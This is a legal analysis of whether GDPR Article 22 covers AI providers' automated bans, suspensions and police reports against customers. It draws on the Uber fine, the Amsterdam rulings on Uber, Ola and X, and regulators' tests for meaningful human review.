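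Much depends on the customer's circumstances, as three examples show. A hobbyist pays for a chatbot and uses it to write stories. The freelance security tester in Lyon writes most of her code with the same service and would struggle to meet her deadlines without it. An employee at a design firm uses her employer's account. The table gives the likely answer for each if no person takes part in the decision.

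| Sanction | Hobbyist | Freelance tester | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blocked reply, or a switch to a weaker model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Warning | Not covered | Not covered by itself | Not covered by itself |
| Loss of a feature or model for a week | Not covered | Arguable if she loses paid work | Unlikely |
| Suspension of the whole account | Unlikely if short | Likely if it lasts long enough to cost her clients | Unlikely |
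| Permanent ban | Probably covered, because the contract ends | Very probably covered | Unlikely, unless the employer punishes her for it |
| Report to the police | Probably significant enough | Probably significant enough | Probably significant enough |

**Blocked replies and warnings.** A blocked reply delays the tester by a few minutes while she rephrases the question or looks for the answer elsewhere. The effect would be harder to dismiss if blocks kept her from much of her work for months. Even then, a filter that treats everyone's words alike involves little evaluation of her personally. Her argument is stronger if the software reacts to her own history, as OpenAI's extra safety checks do, because the provider has then evaluated her and changed her service as a result. But a short delay on each request still affects her far less than the refusal of a loan would.

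A warning has even less effect until it counts toward a ban. She can then contest it along with the ban, just as she could contest the earlier flags.

If OpenAI's cybersecurity checks cut off access to its strongest hacking models for a week, the hobbyist would hardly notice, but the tester might miss a deadline and lose a client. Although a week is not "prolonged", the Working Party's criteria are alternatives, so she could argue that losing a client affects her circumstances enough to qualify. A court might well reject that argument if it compared her week without the models to the loss of a university place.

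Whether Article 22 covers the suspension of a whole account depends largely on how long the suspension lasts and whether it has an end date. If the account stays closed until an employee reviews it, the suspension works like a ban until then, and that may be a long time even if the provider calls the measure "temporary".

If the ban is permanent, the tester may lose the code she kept in her conversations and any tools she built on the provider's model. Her income may drop while she replaces them. This is close to the Working Party's employment examples, so she probably meets the test even if the end of her contract does not count.

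The provider would answer that the banned customer can move to a competitor. OQ could also have tried another bank, and the CJEU did not ask whether another bank would have accepted her. But SCHUFA supplies many lenders, so a low score could affect OQ's applications to other banks too, whereas a misuse score is normally used only by the provider that produced it. In that respect, a ban by one AI company is less serious than a bad credit score. The difference would shrink if providers exchanged lists of banned people and refused them automatically. Anthropic shares intelligence with industry partners, but this need not include the names of ordinary customers.

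The hobbyist has a weaker case than the tester. He can write his stories with another chatbot, so without the contract argument he would probably fail. His case would be stronger if the sanction extended beyond the chatbot. A Google ban that also cut him off from years of email and documents would be a serious and possibly permanent loss. The case could also be stronger for a blind customer who relies on a chatbot to describe letters and street signs, or for someone with another disability who cannot easily switch products.

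Providers usually do not know which of their customers are in such a position. Asking people about their jobs and disabilities before banning them would mean collecting more personal data, some of it especially sensitive. Because the Working Party asked about a decision's *potential* effects, it makes more sense to assess each type of sanction by what it can do to the people likely to receive it. Providers should assume that Article 22 applies to permanent bans on individuals.

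If an AI provider bans a whole company because one employee asked for malware, the other employees would have difficulty relying on Article 22 because the decision concerns their employer, not them. They lose a useful tool but keep their jobs and salaries. The Working Party did accept that other people's actions can lead to significant effects on a person, and gave the example of a credit card company that lowers a customer's limit after analysing other people who live in the same area and use the same shops. But that company still made a decision about the customer himself.

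Her case is much stronger if the provider's software identifies her as the culprit and her employer dismisses her on that basis. An employer that nearly always accepts such findings draws strongly on them, as the banks did on SCHUFA's scores, so the finding itself could be a decision under Article 22. If the employer investigates for itself and hears her side, her case is no longer comparable to SCHUFA.

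**Reports to the police.** An automatic report can lead to a search or an arrest, as the Strasbourg case showed, and most people would consider that significant. It is less certain that the report is the relevant decision, because police officers judge for themselves whether to act and, unlike the banks in the SCHUFA case, may well ignore most of what they receive. The question may seldom arise, since OpenAI says it investigates more thoroughly before notifying the police.

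### The dispute over content moderation

Supervisory authorities and large technology companies disagree about how much of this analysis is right. Their dispute began with social media and online marketplaces, but it concerns the same words in Article 22.

The EDPB wrote in its 2025 draft that a service's decision to remove allegedly illegal content could significantly affect the person who posted it. If it did, and no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, Article 22 would prohibit the removal unless an exception applied. The EDPB also thought it likely that when platforms suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal material or file baseless complaints, the suspensions "may significantly affect their rights". Elsewhere, it mentioned damage to a person's reputation as a possible harm.

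The point about suspensions applies to AI services more readily than the point about removals. People can depend on a chatbot account, as they can on a social media account, but blocking a chatbot's reply does not take away an audience the way removing a post can.

In its reply to the consultation, Meta rejected almost all of this. It argued that Article 22 is a narrow rule for decisions about things such as pensions, credit and essential medicines, and that removing a post, or even suspending an account for breaking the terms, is not that serious. It added that large platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year and that people can review only a small fraction of them. It warned that under the EDPB's approach, harmful material would spread while it waited for review.

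Meta's point about scale is a serious practical one, but it does not affect whether a sanction is significant. A person who loses her livelihood through an automatic ban is harmed just as much if the software banned a million others the same day. The volume of cases may help a company argue that it needs automation, which is relevant to the exceptions in Article 22(2).

The examples that Meta quotes from the Working Party do not settle the matter either. The Working Party offered them as decisions that could qualify, not as a minimum threshold. Meta also does not address the separate example of a cancelled contract, which fits a banned account best.

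Two more of Meta's arguments apply to some sanctions but not others. Meta reads recital 71 of the GDPR as limiting Article 22 to evaluations of a person, not routine processing. That reading may exclude a filter that checks one message, but it hardly excludes a tally of someone's violations. Meta also notes that software can examine content in anonymised form, without processing personal data. But once the software closes a particular person's account, the company has linked the result to that person.

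Meta also argues that the EDPB overlooked the human oversight in its appeals process. But Article 22(3) requires companies to offer human intervention for certain automated decisions that Article 22 already covers. If the chance to appeal meant a decision was no longer automated, that safeguard would have little effect.

Google's *Response to the EDPB on the draft Guidelines 03/2025* (2025) made a more limited complaint. It called the draft's interpretation unreasonably expansive and asked the EDPB to keep the threshold proportionate. It objected that the draft might treat the removal of illegal content, the loss of account privileges and even the display of a particular advertisement as significant. Google has a point that the draft ranged widely, since an advertisement and a closed account have little in common. Google also argued that automated moderation is expected and expressly authorised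 under the DSA. That argument partly undermines its position, because Article 22 requires legal authorisation only for decisions it would otherwise prohibit.

Civil society groups were more favourable. EDRi (2025), a European network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the draft's attention to the error rates of machine-learning moderation tools and the harm they can do at scale. It also wanted the EDPB to stress that a company does not satisfy the GDPR merely by complying with the DSA. Error rates are a good reason to regulate automated bans, but whether Article 22 covers a ban depends on its effect, and a correct ban can end a contract or a career just as an incorrect one can.

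The EDPB adopted the final guidelines in September 2026 and made some concessions. According to its report on the consultation, it added a footnote to the chapter on advertising in response to criticism that it read Article 22 too broadly. However, none of the changes the report lists exempts removals or account suspensions. In the final summary, the EDPB still leaves open the possibility that merely showing someone particular content through a recommender system may be a "decision" under Article 22, notably where the consequences can be serious. It is therefore unlikely to accept that closing an account can never qualify.

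The more important change to the exceptions is that the EDPB now accepts that the DSA provides the safeguards Article 22(2)(b) requires of a law authorising automated decisions. It also calls content moderation a substantial public interest. Platforms therefore get much of the practical freedom they wanted, though the EDPB does not accept their claim that moderation falls below the threshold. AI companies gain less, because the EDPB made the change in its chapter on notices of illegal content and referred to Article 16(6) of the DSA, which covers how hosting services process those notices. A provider that bans the tester after its own classifier detects a breach of its rules has received no such notice, and what she wrote may be legal.

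## What have courts and regulators decided about automated account suspensions?

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest GDPR fine to date, for letting software shut drivers out of their accounts. Courts in Amsterdam had already ruled on bans by Uber and its competitor Ola, and on a restriction that X (formerly Twitter) placed on one user's account. These cases concern drivers and a social media user, so they apply to the security tester in Lyon only by analogy. The analogy is closest when an automatic suspension costs someone income.

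### The fine on Uber

The case began when 171 French drivers turned to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained to the CNIL on their behalf in 2020. The AP led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and the CNIL cooperated. The drivers waited about six years for a decision.

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated a driver's account if it detected possible fraud or if passengers' ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, which is based on the decision itself, gives two examples of suspected fraud.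 The software flagged some drivers as taking needless detours to raise the fare, and others as accepting trips they did not intend to complete.

Both examples involve a judgement about intent. A driver might take a detour to commit fraud or to avoid a closed road, and the route alone may not show which. An AI provider has the same difficulty when its classifier detects attack code and the provider has to guess what the customer wants it for.

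The AP's reasoning on Article 22 was short, as summarised in the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The AP found that the deactivations were automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention", and that they significantly affected drivers because a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money. The EDPB's summary also refers to the income that drivers lost "via Uber". Neither summary mentions whether the drivers could have worked for another taxi app. What is publicly known about the case therefore doesn't support an AI provider's argument that a ban has no significant effect because the customer can use a competitor's chatbot.

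The AP applied this reasoning to temporary deactivations as well as permanent ones. Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, but the AP still counted them, and neither summary gives a minimum length for a suspension to count. Losing a week's income significantly affects a driver even if the account reopens the following week. This is a problem for any provider that wants to suspend accounts first and review them later.

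Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch data protection authority, said a human being should have looked at these decisions first. In a statement to the Associated Press, Uber stressed that drivers can appeal if they believe the company made a mistake (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). But an appeal comes after the driver has lost the income, and it covers only drivers who file one.

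### What remains open in the Uber case

Uber says it never automated a permanent deactivation, but the AP says software sometimes removed low-rated drivers permanently. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber told another outlet it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. "No longer" suggests that it once did, though the wording may be the reporter's. Uber could win its appeal on permanent deactivations and still lose on temporary suspensions, because it reportedly defends those by saying they were short, not that a person imposed them.

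It is less clear how the AP dealt with the exceptions in Article 22(2). Uber might have argued that fast automatic suspensions were necessary for its contracts with drivers. According to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026), a commentary for companies, the AP's announcement does not state whether Uber invoked an exception, and the full decision was still unpublished in August. Because the AP found a breach, it cannot have accepted that an exception applied. But it may have rejected the contract argument or never had to consider it. Unless the AP rejected that argument, AI providers can learn little from the decision about their own contracts.

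The AP has explained only in outline how it calculated the fine. It started from Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about €44.5 billion, and followed the European guidelines on calculating fines. The legal maximum of 4% would have been about €1.78 billion, and the actual fine is about 1.85% of turnover (PPC Land, 2026). The fine also covers a second breach, Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions. The AP has not said how much of the fine is for each breach.

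The fine was larger because it was based on Uber's 2025 turnover rather than its turnover during the years of the conduct, when the company was smaller. Under this method, an AI provider whose revenue doubles or triples within a year could face a very large fine for an old breach by the time a regulator decides.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate, saying that the policies were "historic" and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The first argument has some merit, and the AP accepts that the violations have stopped. The second is weaker than it sounds because the figure covers only one year and excludes everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published its own total.

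Uber's appeal was still pending when the EDPB reported the case on 8 October 2026. The fine may well be reduced. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis in which close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge. A lower fine would not necessarily change the finding on Article 22. Uber may also have to pay compensation. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action.

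### The reviewers in Kraków

The AP's case involved decisions made without any human involvement. The Amsterdam courts had a harder case, in which Uber said its employees had checked every ban.

The first rulings conflicted. On 24 February 2021, the Amsterdam District Court declared that Uber had ended drivers' contracts and deactivated their accounts by solely automated decisions, according to slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a blog hosted by Leiden University. Uber had not appeared in court, so the drivers' claim went unchallenged. Two weeks later, in a case that Uber did contest, the same court accepted that Uber's staff had been meaningfully involved.

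The drivers in the contested case appealed. Uber had notified them that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. Nobody from the company had spoken to them or asked for their side, and they lost a significant part of their income. They asked to see the data behind the accusation. Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person demand meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision that falls under Article 22, so the court had to determine whether the bans were solely automated.

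Uber argued that its decisions to ban drivers were not fully automated, because its software only flagged possible fraud and one or more members of a "Risk team" in Kraków then investigated by hand. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence on 4 April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than a symbolic act. Uber gave no examples or figures to show that, after a warning and a temporary block, the team had spoken to a driver and taken the conversation into account when deciding on a permanent ban.

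The judges found that Uber had not proved that its employees in Kraków had done enough, without finding that they had done nothing. This makes the judgment more demanding for companies, because an outsider can rarely show what happened inside a review team. Uber held any records that existed, so it had to produce them.

Uber claimed that a person had investigated every case. Most AI providers promise less in their published descriptions. Google and OpenAI, for example, write in their general policies that staff "may" review flagged material. If the tester sued over a ban, that statement would not help the provider. The provider would need the record of her own case, with the name or role of the person who reviewed it and some sign of what that person considered.

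The judgment also required Uber to give the drivers the data behind the deactivations, in a form that let them check whether the data were accurate and lawfully used. According to Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks working conditions, the court rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply.

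The Court of Appeal decided related cases involving Uber and Ola on the same day. British Uber drivers had asked how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings. Six of them had lost their accounts after Uber accused them of fraud or of other activities that might harm the company or its users. Ola drivers had asked about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how the company allocated trips. Legal scholar Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court granted most of the drivers' requests across the cases.

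Ola's fraud probability score is the closest in these cases to an AI provider's misuse score. It estimates the risk that someone is breaking the rules, and Ola calculates and uses it internally. Unlike SCHUFA, Ola could not say that a bank had made the real decision. The district court had already ordered Ola in March 2021 to be more open about the data behind suspensions and wage penalties, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021).

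In the Uber and Ola judgments, the drivers won access to information, but the courts did not impose a fine or prohibit automated bans as such. Three years later, the AP's decision went further and penalised the company for automating the deactivations.

### The post that X mistook for child abuse

On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch journalist and doctoral researcher, posted on X about the EU's plans to scan private messages for child abuse images. The post said the chats of hundreds of millions of people would be scanned to find a relatively small number of criminals. It linked to a news article whose headline contained the Dutch word for child pornography.

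X's automatic detection system flagged the post as a possible violation of its rules against child sexual exploitation. For the next five days, Mekić's account and posts did not appear in searches on the platform. X did not tell him, and he found out when other users said they couldn't find him. He asked the company for his data on 13 October. On 16 October, X reviewed the post, concluded it had made a mistake and lifted the restriction, again without telling him.

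A month after Mekić, a journalist and researcher, made his request, X sent him references to its privacy policy. It did not identify the post until January 2024, after he had gone to court. The company also wrote that it had safeguards to keep its automated systems from restricting journalists and researchers by mistake.

On 4 July 2024, the Amsterdam district court ruled that X's answers to Mekić's request for personal data were neither transparent nor specific enough (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). A company must explain what it did with the requester's data, and general statements about what it might do are not enough. X had pointed out that Mekić might want to write about its systems. The court replied that people do not have to justify a request for their own data, and it found no abuse of the right to request it.

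The court ordered X to give Mekić comprehensive information about the automated decision, including the factors that went into it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that X would owe him €4,000 for each day it failed to comply.

The court wrote that a person is entitled to this information if the company has made a solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, and it quoted the Working Party's criteria. The order therefore implies that a five-day loss of visibility in searches met that test, even though Mekić kept his account and could still post. By that standard, the tester's week without the strongest hacking models would be more likely to qualify than the Working Party's examples of jobs and university places suggest.

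This one decision does not safely support broad conclusions, however, because restricting a journalist's reach also affects his work and his freedom of expression. The reason for the flag was also unusually damaging, with a stigma that a week without a coding tool does not carry. Mekić feared that X had automatically reported him to the American clearing house for child abuse reports, and he asked the court to make X disclose what it had shared.

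X appealed and lost again on 14 April 2026, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered it to give Mekić extensive access to his data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*. X had cited trade secrets to justify blacking out large parts of its internal moderation notes. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judgment shows that trade secrets do not automatically justify refusing access. Three days after the judgment, two members of the Dutch parliament asked the government what the ruling meant for the right of access in the Netherlands and Europe.

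Mekić won a parallel case under the DSA because X had failed to give him a clear and specific statement of reasons for the restriction. A paying subscriber, he also asked for compensation for the days the service did not work properly. He put his loss at $1.87, according to DSA Observatory's *The DSA's first shadow banning case*.

The small sum shows why financial loss is a poor measure of the effect on a customer. A chatbot subscription also costs little, but the tester could lose a client worth many times the monthly fee if their account is suspended.

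A court in Ghent ruled similarly against Meta, which had also made a user's content less visible. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, Meta had broken the GDPR by not telling the user that it made automated decisions, how they worked and what consequences they could have.

### A stricter rule for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) now also protects people who work through apps such as Uber. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their accounts. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the competence and authority to override them. Under Article 11, the platform must give reasons for its decision and, if the worker asks for a review, must in principle send a precise written reply within two weeks.

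Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country is late, a driver there generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, because directives are addressed to governments. The driver would have to rely on the GDPR instead.

The directive is simpler to apply than Article 22 because a platform breaks the rule if software alone suspends a driver's account. The driver does not have to show that the suspension had a significant effect, and the platform cannot justify it by pointing to a contract or the driver's consent.

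This protection does not cover AI customers. The tester uses a chatbot for her work, but she finds her own clients and they pay her directly, so she does not work through the provider's platform the way a driver works through Uber. A provider could even cite the directive against her, arguing that the legislature would hardly have needed a special rule for workers if Article 22 already required a human decision for every suspended account.

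That argument proves only that Article 22 has exceptions, which is clear from its text. The directive removes those exceptions for one group of people, who also no longer have to argue over what counts as significant. It does not make an automatic ban any less significant for someone outside the group. The AP did not need the directive to fine Uber, because it applied the GDPR to conduct that ended years before the deadline.

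### How much does a banned AI customer have in common with a driver?

A driver works through the app, so closing the account immediately stops the income from it, and the connection between the ban and the loss is obvious. A chatbot customer buys a tool, so the tester's clients can still call her after a ban, and she can write code without help or switch to another model. If she works more slowly and misses a deadline, she has to show how the ban led to the loss.

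This is the biggest difference between the two situations, and its size depends on the customer. It is large for the hobbyist who writes stories, since he loses no income, but small for a developer who has built a paid app on the provider's model and sells it under her own name. If the provider closes her account, the app stops working, her subscribers leave, and she may need weeks to rebuild it on another model. She is in nearly the same position as a driver whose account Uber has blocked, except that her customers come to her directly.

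Employment status does not separate the two groups, because Article 22 protects a "data subject" whether or not that person works for the company. Uber drivers may be self-employed, and in January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all of them as employees, according to Eurofound. Supervisory authorities and courts have also applied Article 22 to consumers. In August 2026, according to PPC Land, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm for running automated credit checks on potential customers before visiting their homes.

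The tester's case resembles Mekić's more than the drivers' in how the software reaches its conclusion. Uber's systems analyzed routes and ratings, while X's system analyzed words and apparently could not distinguish a post about a law against child abuse from one promoting it. The tester's requests for attack code could be misread in the same way. A language model would probably interpret Mekić's post better than X's system did in 2023. But it still cannot verify that the tester has a contract with the server's owner, which a person could do by asking her.

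An AI provider can argue that it needs to act faster than Uber, because a driver who pads a fare costs a passenger a few euros, while a customer with working attack code could shut down a hospital while the provider waits for a reviewer. This is a good reason to stop the dangerous replies immediately, which Article 22 almost certainly allows, but a weaker reason to close the whole account automatically. The provider could block requests for attack code, let the tester continue her other work, and have an employee decide about the ban. That would not be enough where the danger comes from the account as a whole, for example because someone is running a large fraud through thousands of harmless-looking requests.

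The number of cases also differs. Uber counted 126 European drivers who lost their accounts over low ratings in a year, while Anthropic imposed 11.4 million bans worldwide in six months. Many of the banned accounts may have belonged to people who had barely used them or who held hundreds of accounts, and who would have little in common with a driver. But others may have belonged to people like the tester, and neither the AP nor the Amsterdam courts excused a company because most of its decisions were harmless.

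A supervisory authority applying the Uber decision to an AI company would therefore do best to start with individual paying customers who lost work after an automatic suspension. It would have to establish the loss case by case or show that the provider's sanctions typically have this effect. The best-known GDPR penalty against an AI provider, the €15 million fine Italy's authority imposed on OpenAI, offers no guidance on this because it concerned matters such as the data used to train ChatGPT, not banned users. A Rome court annulled the fine in 2026 on jurisdictional grounds.

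## What counts as meaningful human involvement?

A provider can keep a ban outside Article 22 by having a person make the decision. The GDPR does not specify how much that person must do, and the word "meaningful" does not appear in the article. It comes from the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, which require oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying computer-generated profiles to people without influencing the result does not count as meaningful involvement.

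Regulators have since added detail. The fullest text is *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), which issued a draft in March 2025. The final version followed on 23 July and covers the same four areas (people, technology, process and governance), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains why human checks often fail. It was issued by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions and later turned the analysis into a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The EDPS offers neither document as legal interpretation, so a company could complete the checklist and still breach Article 22.

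British guidance is useful only as a comparison, because UK law has moved away from the EU's. The UK's new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. In its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), still asks whether a person was meaningfully involved. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) noted evidence that organisations apply this requirement inconsistently.

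### Six tests

Together, these documents support six tests for meaningful human involvement. A reviewer needs authority, competence, information, time and independence from the software's decision. The company also needs records showing that its reviewers sometimes overrule the software.

Authority means being able to change the outcome in practice. The AP describes a manager who receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it names the wrong person, but has never been told how to correct the system. Fear can also stop people from using their authority. Staff at Polish job centres could override software that sorted unemployed people into categories, but a handbook warned them that the system recorded every change, and they rarely made any. Reviewers also need a suitable range of options. If a reviewer can only confirm or reject a ban, he cannot give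 the security tester in Lyon a warning or restrict only her access to the strongest hacking models.

A competent reviewer can make the decision without the software and understands roughly how it reaches its results and how often it is wrong. In the tester's case, the reviewer would have to know what a commissioned security test looks like. Few people are expert in both computer security and machine learning, so a provider might follow the AP's suggestion and have specialists review difficult cases together.

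The reviewer may need more information than the software had. The AP gives the example of a warehouse worker whom an algorithm flags for clocking in late, when a colleague could quickly see that he had been at the dentist. For the tester, the missing fact is her contract with the client, which the provider might discover only by asking her. The AP does not require a conversation in every case, and it warns that requests for more information can be a burden. But in its 2025 letter to the Dutch tax authority, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, it wrote that a review may not be meaningful enough if the employee lacks relevant data, including anything the person concerned could add, or cannot consider individual circumstances.

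None of these documents sets a minimum review time. The EDPS points out that checking whether a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Similarly, a reviewer can quickly confirm that an uploaded picture is identical to a known abuse image, but needs longer to work out why someone wants attack code. According to the AP's letter, time pressure can make a decision "solely automated" even though an employee took part. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift.

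Reviewers find it hard to judge independently because people tend to interpret later information in light of what they saw first, an effect called anchoring. The AP warns that a red risk score or a label such as "potential fraudster" can influence reviewers before they have looked at any evidence. A provider could have reviewers record their own view before they see the score, at least in some cases. It could also add randomly chosen accounts that the software did not flag, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone in the queue is guilty. The German lawyer Thomas Helbing suggests in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that reviewers be required to justify decisions that follow the software's proposal, so agreeing would no longer be the easy option.

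Pressure from an employer can also undermine a reviewer's independence. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. An AI provider that pays reviewers by the number of cases they close would create a similar incentive.

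Finally, the provider needs records. The EDPS wants each decision to be traceable to its grounds, and wants organisations to record every override and track how often reviewers disagree with the system. A very low override rate can mean that reviewers are missing mistakes. Suppose a careful second check of a sample shows that 5% of the software's proposed bans are wrong. About 25 of every 500 proposals would then be mistakes, and reviewers who reject only one of the 500 would be missing at least 24 of those 25. A very high override rate is also a bad sign, and the EDPS says that an organisation should not use a system that needs frequent human correction until it has fixed the problem.

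Providers can test reviewers more directly by planting false results and seeing who notices, as the AP proposes. But it warns that people may become less willing to challenge an algorithm when they know their employer is watching.

Some of these tests carry more legal weight than others. Authority, competence and access to the relevant data come directly from the Working Party's guidelines, so a court is most likely to insist on those. Time and independence matter because a reviewer without them cannot properly use the other three. Records are mainly evidence, but a provider may lose its case without them, as Uber did when it could not show what its reviewers in Kraków had done.

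### When must the person step in?

Even a reviewer who passes every test may act too late, so the safest time for review is before the ban. The AP told the tax authority that when software selects people as possible risks, significant effects may begin only after meaningful human involvement. An AI provider can still block dangerous replies while the review is pending.

Suspending the account first and reviewing it soon afterwards is riskier, because the software alone has decided on the suspension. If the tester loses a client before anyone looks at her case, a careful review the following week does not undo the breach. The suspension will seldom have had a significant effect if an employee reviews it within a few hours.

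The provider also has to decide what happens when the review queue is too long. If a suspended account reopens after 48 hours unless a reviewer confirms the suspension, a person is responsible for every lasting ban. But if a suspension becomes permanent because nobody reviewed it, the software has in effect imposed the ban. Helbing likewise writes that merely deciding not to intervene is not human involvement.

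A ban is still solely automated if a person reviews it only on appeal, so Meta's argument about its appeals process fails. In its letter, the AP also rejects the idea that an authority may use profiling to select people as long as a person gets involved after the decision. A provider that relies on appeals for human involvement therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2).

Checking a sample of bans has a similar limit, because if employees review one automatic ban in ten, the other nine customers have had no human decision. Helbing does not count random checks, or weeding out only obviously implausible cases, as human involvement. The EDPS recommends sampling as a way to audit the system, and gives 10% of decision logs as an example. An audit could show an AI provider that its classifier keeps mistaking security work for crime, and lead the provider to reverse many bans at once.

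### Can people decide in advance by approving a rule?

A provider could argue that people made the real decision when they wrote the rule the software applies. The ICO accepts a limited version of this argument in *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?*, which it wrote under the old UK law. If software removes links that exactly match a list of known child abuse material, the ICO does not consider the removal solely automated, because people have already judged the content. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the 2026 draft also excludes systems that merely apply rules set by a person, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type.

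Helbing reads EU law more strictly. In his view, a simple if-then rule can produce an automated decision, and neither programming the software nor helping to train it counts as human involvement. But he thinks Article 22 applies only if the system evaluates the person in some way, so it doesn't cover a door lock that only compares fingerprints.

A typical misuse ban would lack meaningful human involvement under either approach. A classifier that estimates whether a request is malicious does much more than match it against a list. In *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?*, the ICO describes a social media service that disables every account whose score suggests it is a bot, and calls this solely automated. The same reasoning applies to a rule that bans a customer after five malware flags. The manager who approved the rule decided how to treat customers in general, but never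 considered whether the banned customer was doing legitimate testing.

The argument is strongest for exact copies of known abuse images, which leave little to interpret. Even then, the person who classified the image judged the image, not the customer who uploaded it. Banning the customer is a separate decision from removing the image, and may depend on facts that nobody knew when the image was added to the list. The ICO considers perceptual matching, which goes beyond exact copies, more likely to involve solely automated decisions.

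### When software decides who reaches a human

Deciding whether a customer has misused an AI system often takes several steps, and an early one can settle the outcome for some customers before any employee sees their case. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), by the computer scientist Reuben Binns and the legal scholar Michael Veale, argues that a process can have adequate human input in general and still be fully automated for some of the people in it.

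Suppose a provider automatically bans every account with a misuse score above 0.95 and sends those scoring between 0.6 and 0.95 to an employee. On a given day, 800 accounts fall into the first group and 200 into the second. The provider can truthfully say that its staff carefully review 200 cases a day, but the other 800 customers are banned without human review. The tester may well be one of them, because her requests look almost exactly like a criminal's. A high score reflects the software's confidence and can still be wrong. Microsoft brings in an employee when its automated review is not confident enough, which could have the same effect if confident results led directly to a ban.

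Binns and Veale also pointed out that an early step can rule out certain outcomes even if a person makes the last decision. For example, a provider might use a model to screen appeals and pass on only those it classifies as plausible. The employee who reads the remaining appeals, however thorough and fair, cannot help a customer whose appeal the model discarded. It is also unclear which step is "the decision", and whether its significance depends on what could happen to everyone in the process or on what actually happens to one person. Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators could find a clear, fair and consistent answer for many realistic systems.

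Early automated steps arguably only prepare a decision. Helbing writes that automated pre-selection generally does not affect people significantly. He also argues that human review can take place at any stage, provided that a person can change the result on the merits and actually uses that power. This makes sense when a flag only puts the tester's account in a queue, but not when the selection determines the outcome. Helbing excludes cases in which the selection amounts to the final decision.

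The SCHUFA judgment supports Binns and Veale's concern because in that case, too, an early score could count as the decision. But the CJEU did not say how to treat a process in which only some people's cases reach a careful reviewer.

The Dutch data protection authority gave a more practical answer in its advice to the government about tax returns (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). It accepted that software may select cases for people to assess without a special law, if the assessment is meaningful. Its letter to the tax authority adds that the selection must not automatically have other significant effects. Some extra effort or an ordinary check is usually acceptable. That can change quickly if the tax authority stores the person's risk profile or shares it for other purposes, or if the same people are selected repeatedly.

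Under this approach, a person must step in before the first significant effect, so it matters less which step counts as the decision. An AI provider could let a classifier choose accounts for review, but it would have to check what else the flag does. If the flag also sends the tester's name to other companies, or makes the software screen her later requests more strictly, she may suffer even after a reviewer clears her. The provider should therefore reverse those effects when it withdraws the flag.

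The tax authority used more than 100 selection tools and reported human involvement for over three-quarters of them. The AP told it to assess whether that involvement was meaningful, and to examine whether the remaining tools produced automatic decisions with significant effects.

### Can a second AI model be the reviewer?

A second model does not count as human involvement, however well it performs. If a classifier flags the tester and a language model confirms the flag, the whole process is still automated. By default, Microsoft uses a language model to check flagged material. This may reduce errors, but it does not take a resulting ban outside Article 22.

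Article 22's requirements do not depend on whether a person or a model makes fewer mistakes. Still, the best argument for accepting a model as the reviewer is that people are not always better. The AP acknowledges that human reviewers have biases of their own, which can sometimes be a reason to use an algorithm instead. A good model might also read a long conversation more carefully than a tired employee. A provider that believes its software is better than its staff can try to justify automation under one of the exceptions, and it can use evidence of accuracy to show that it treats customers fairly.

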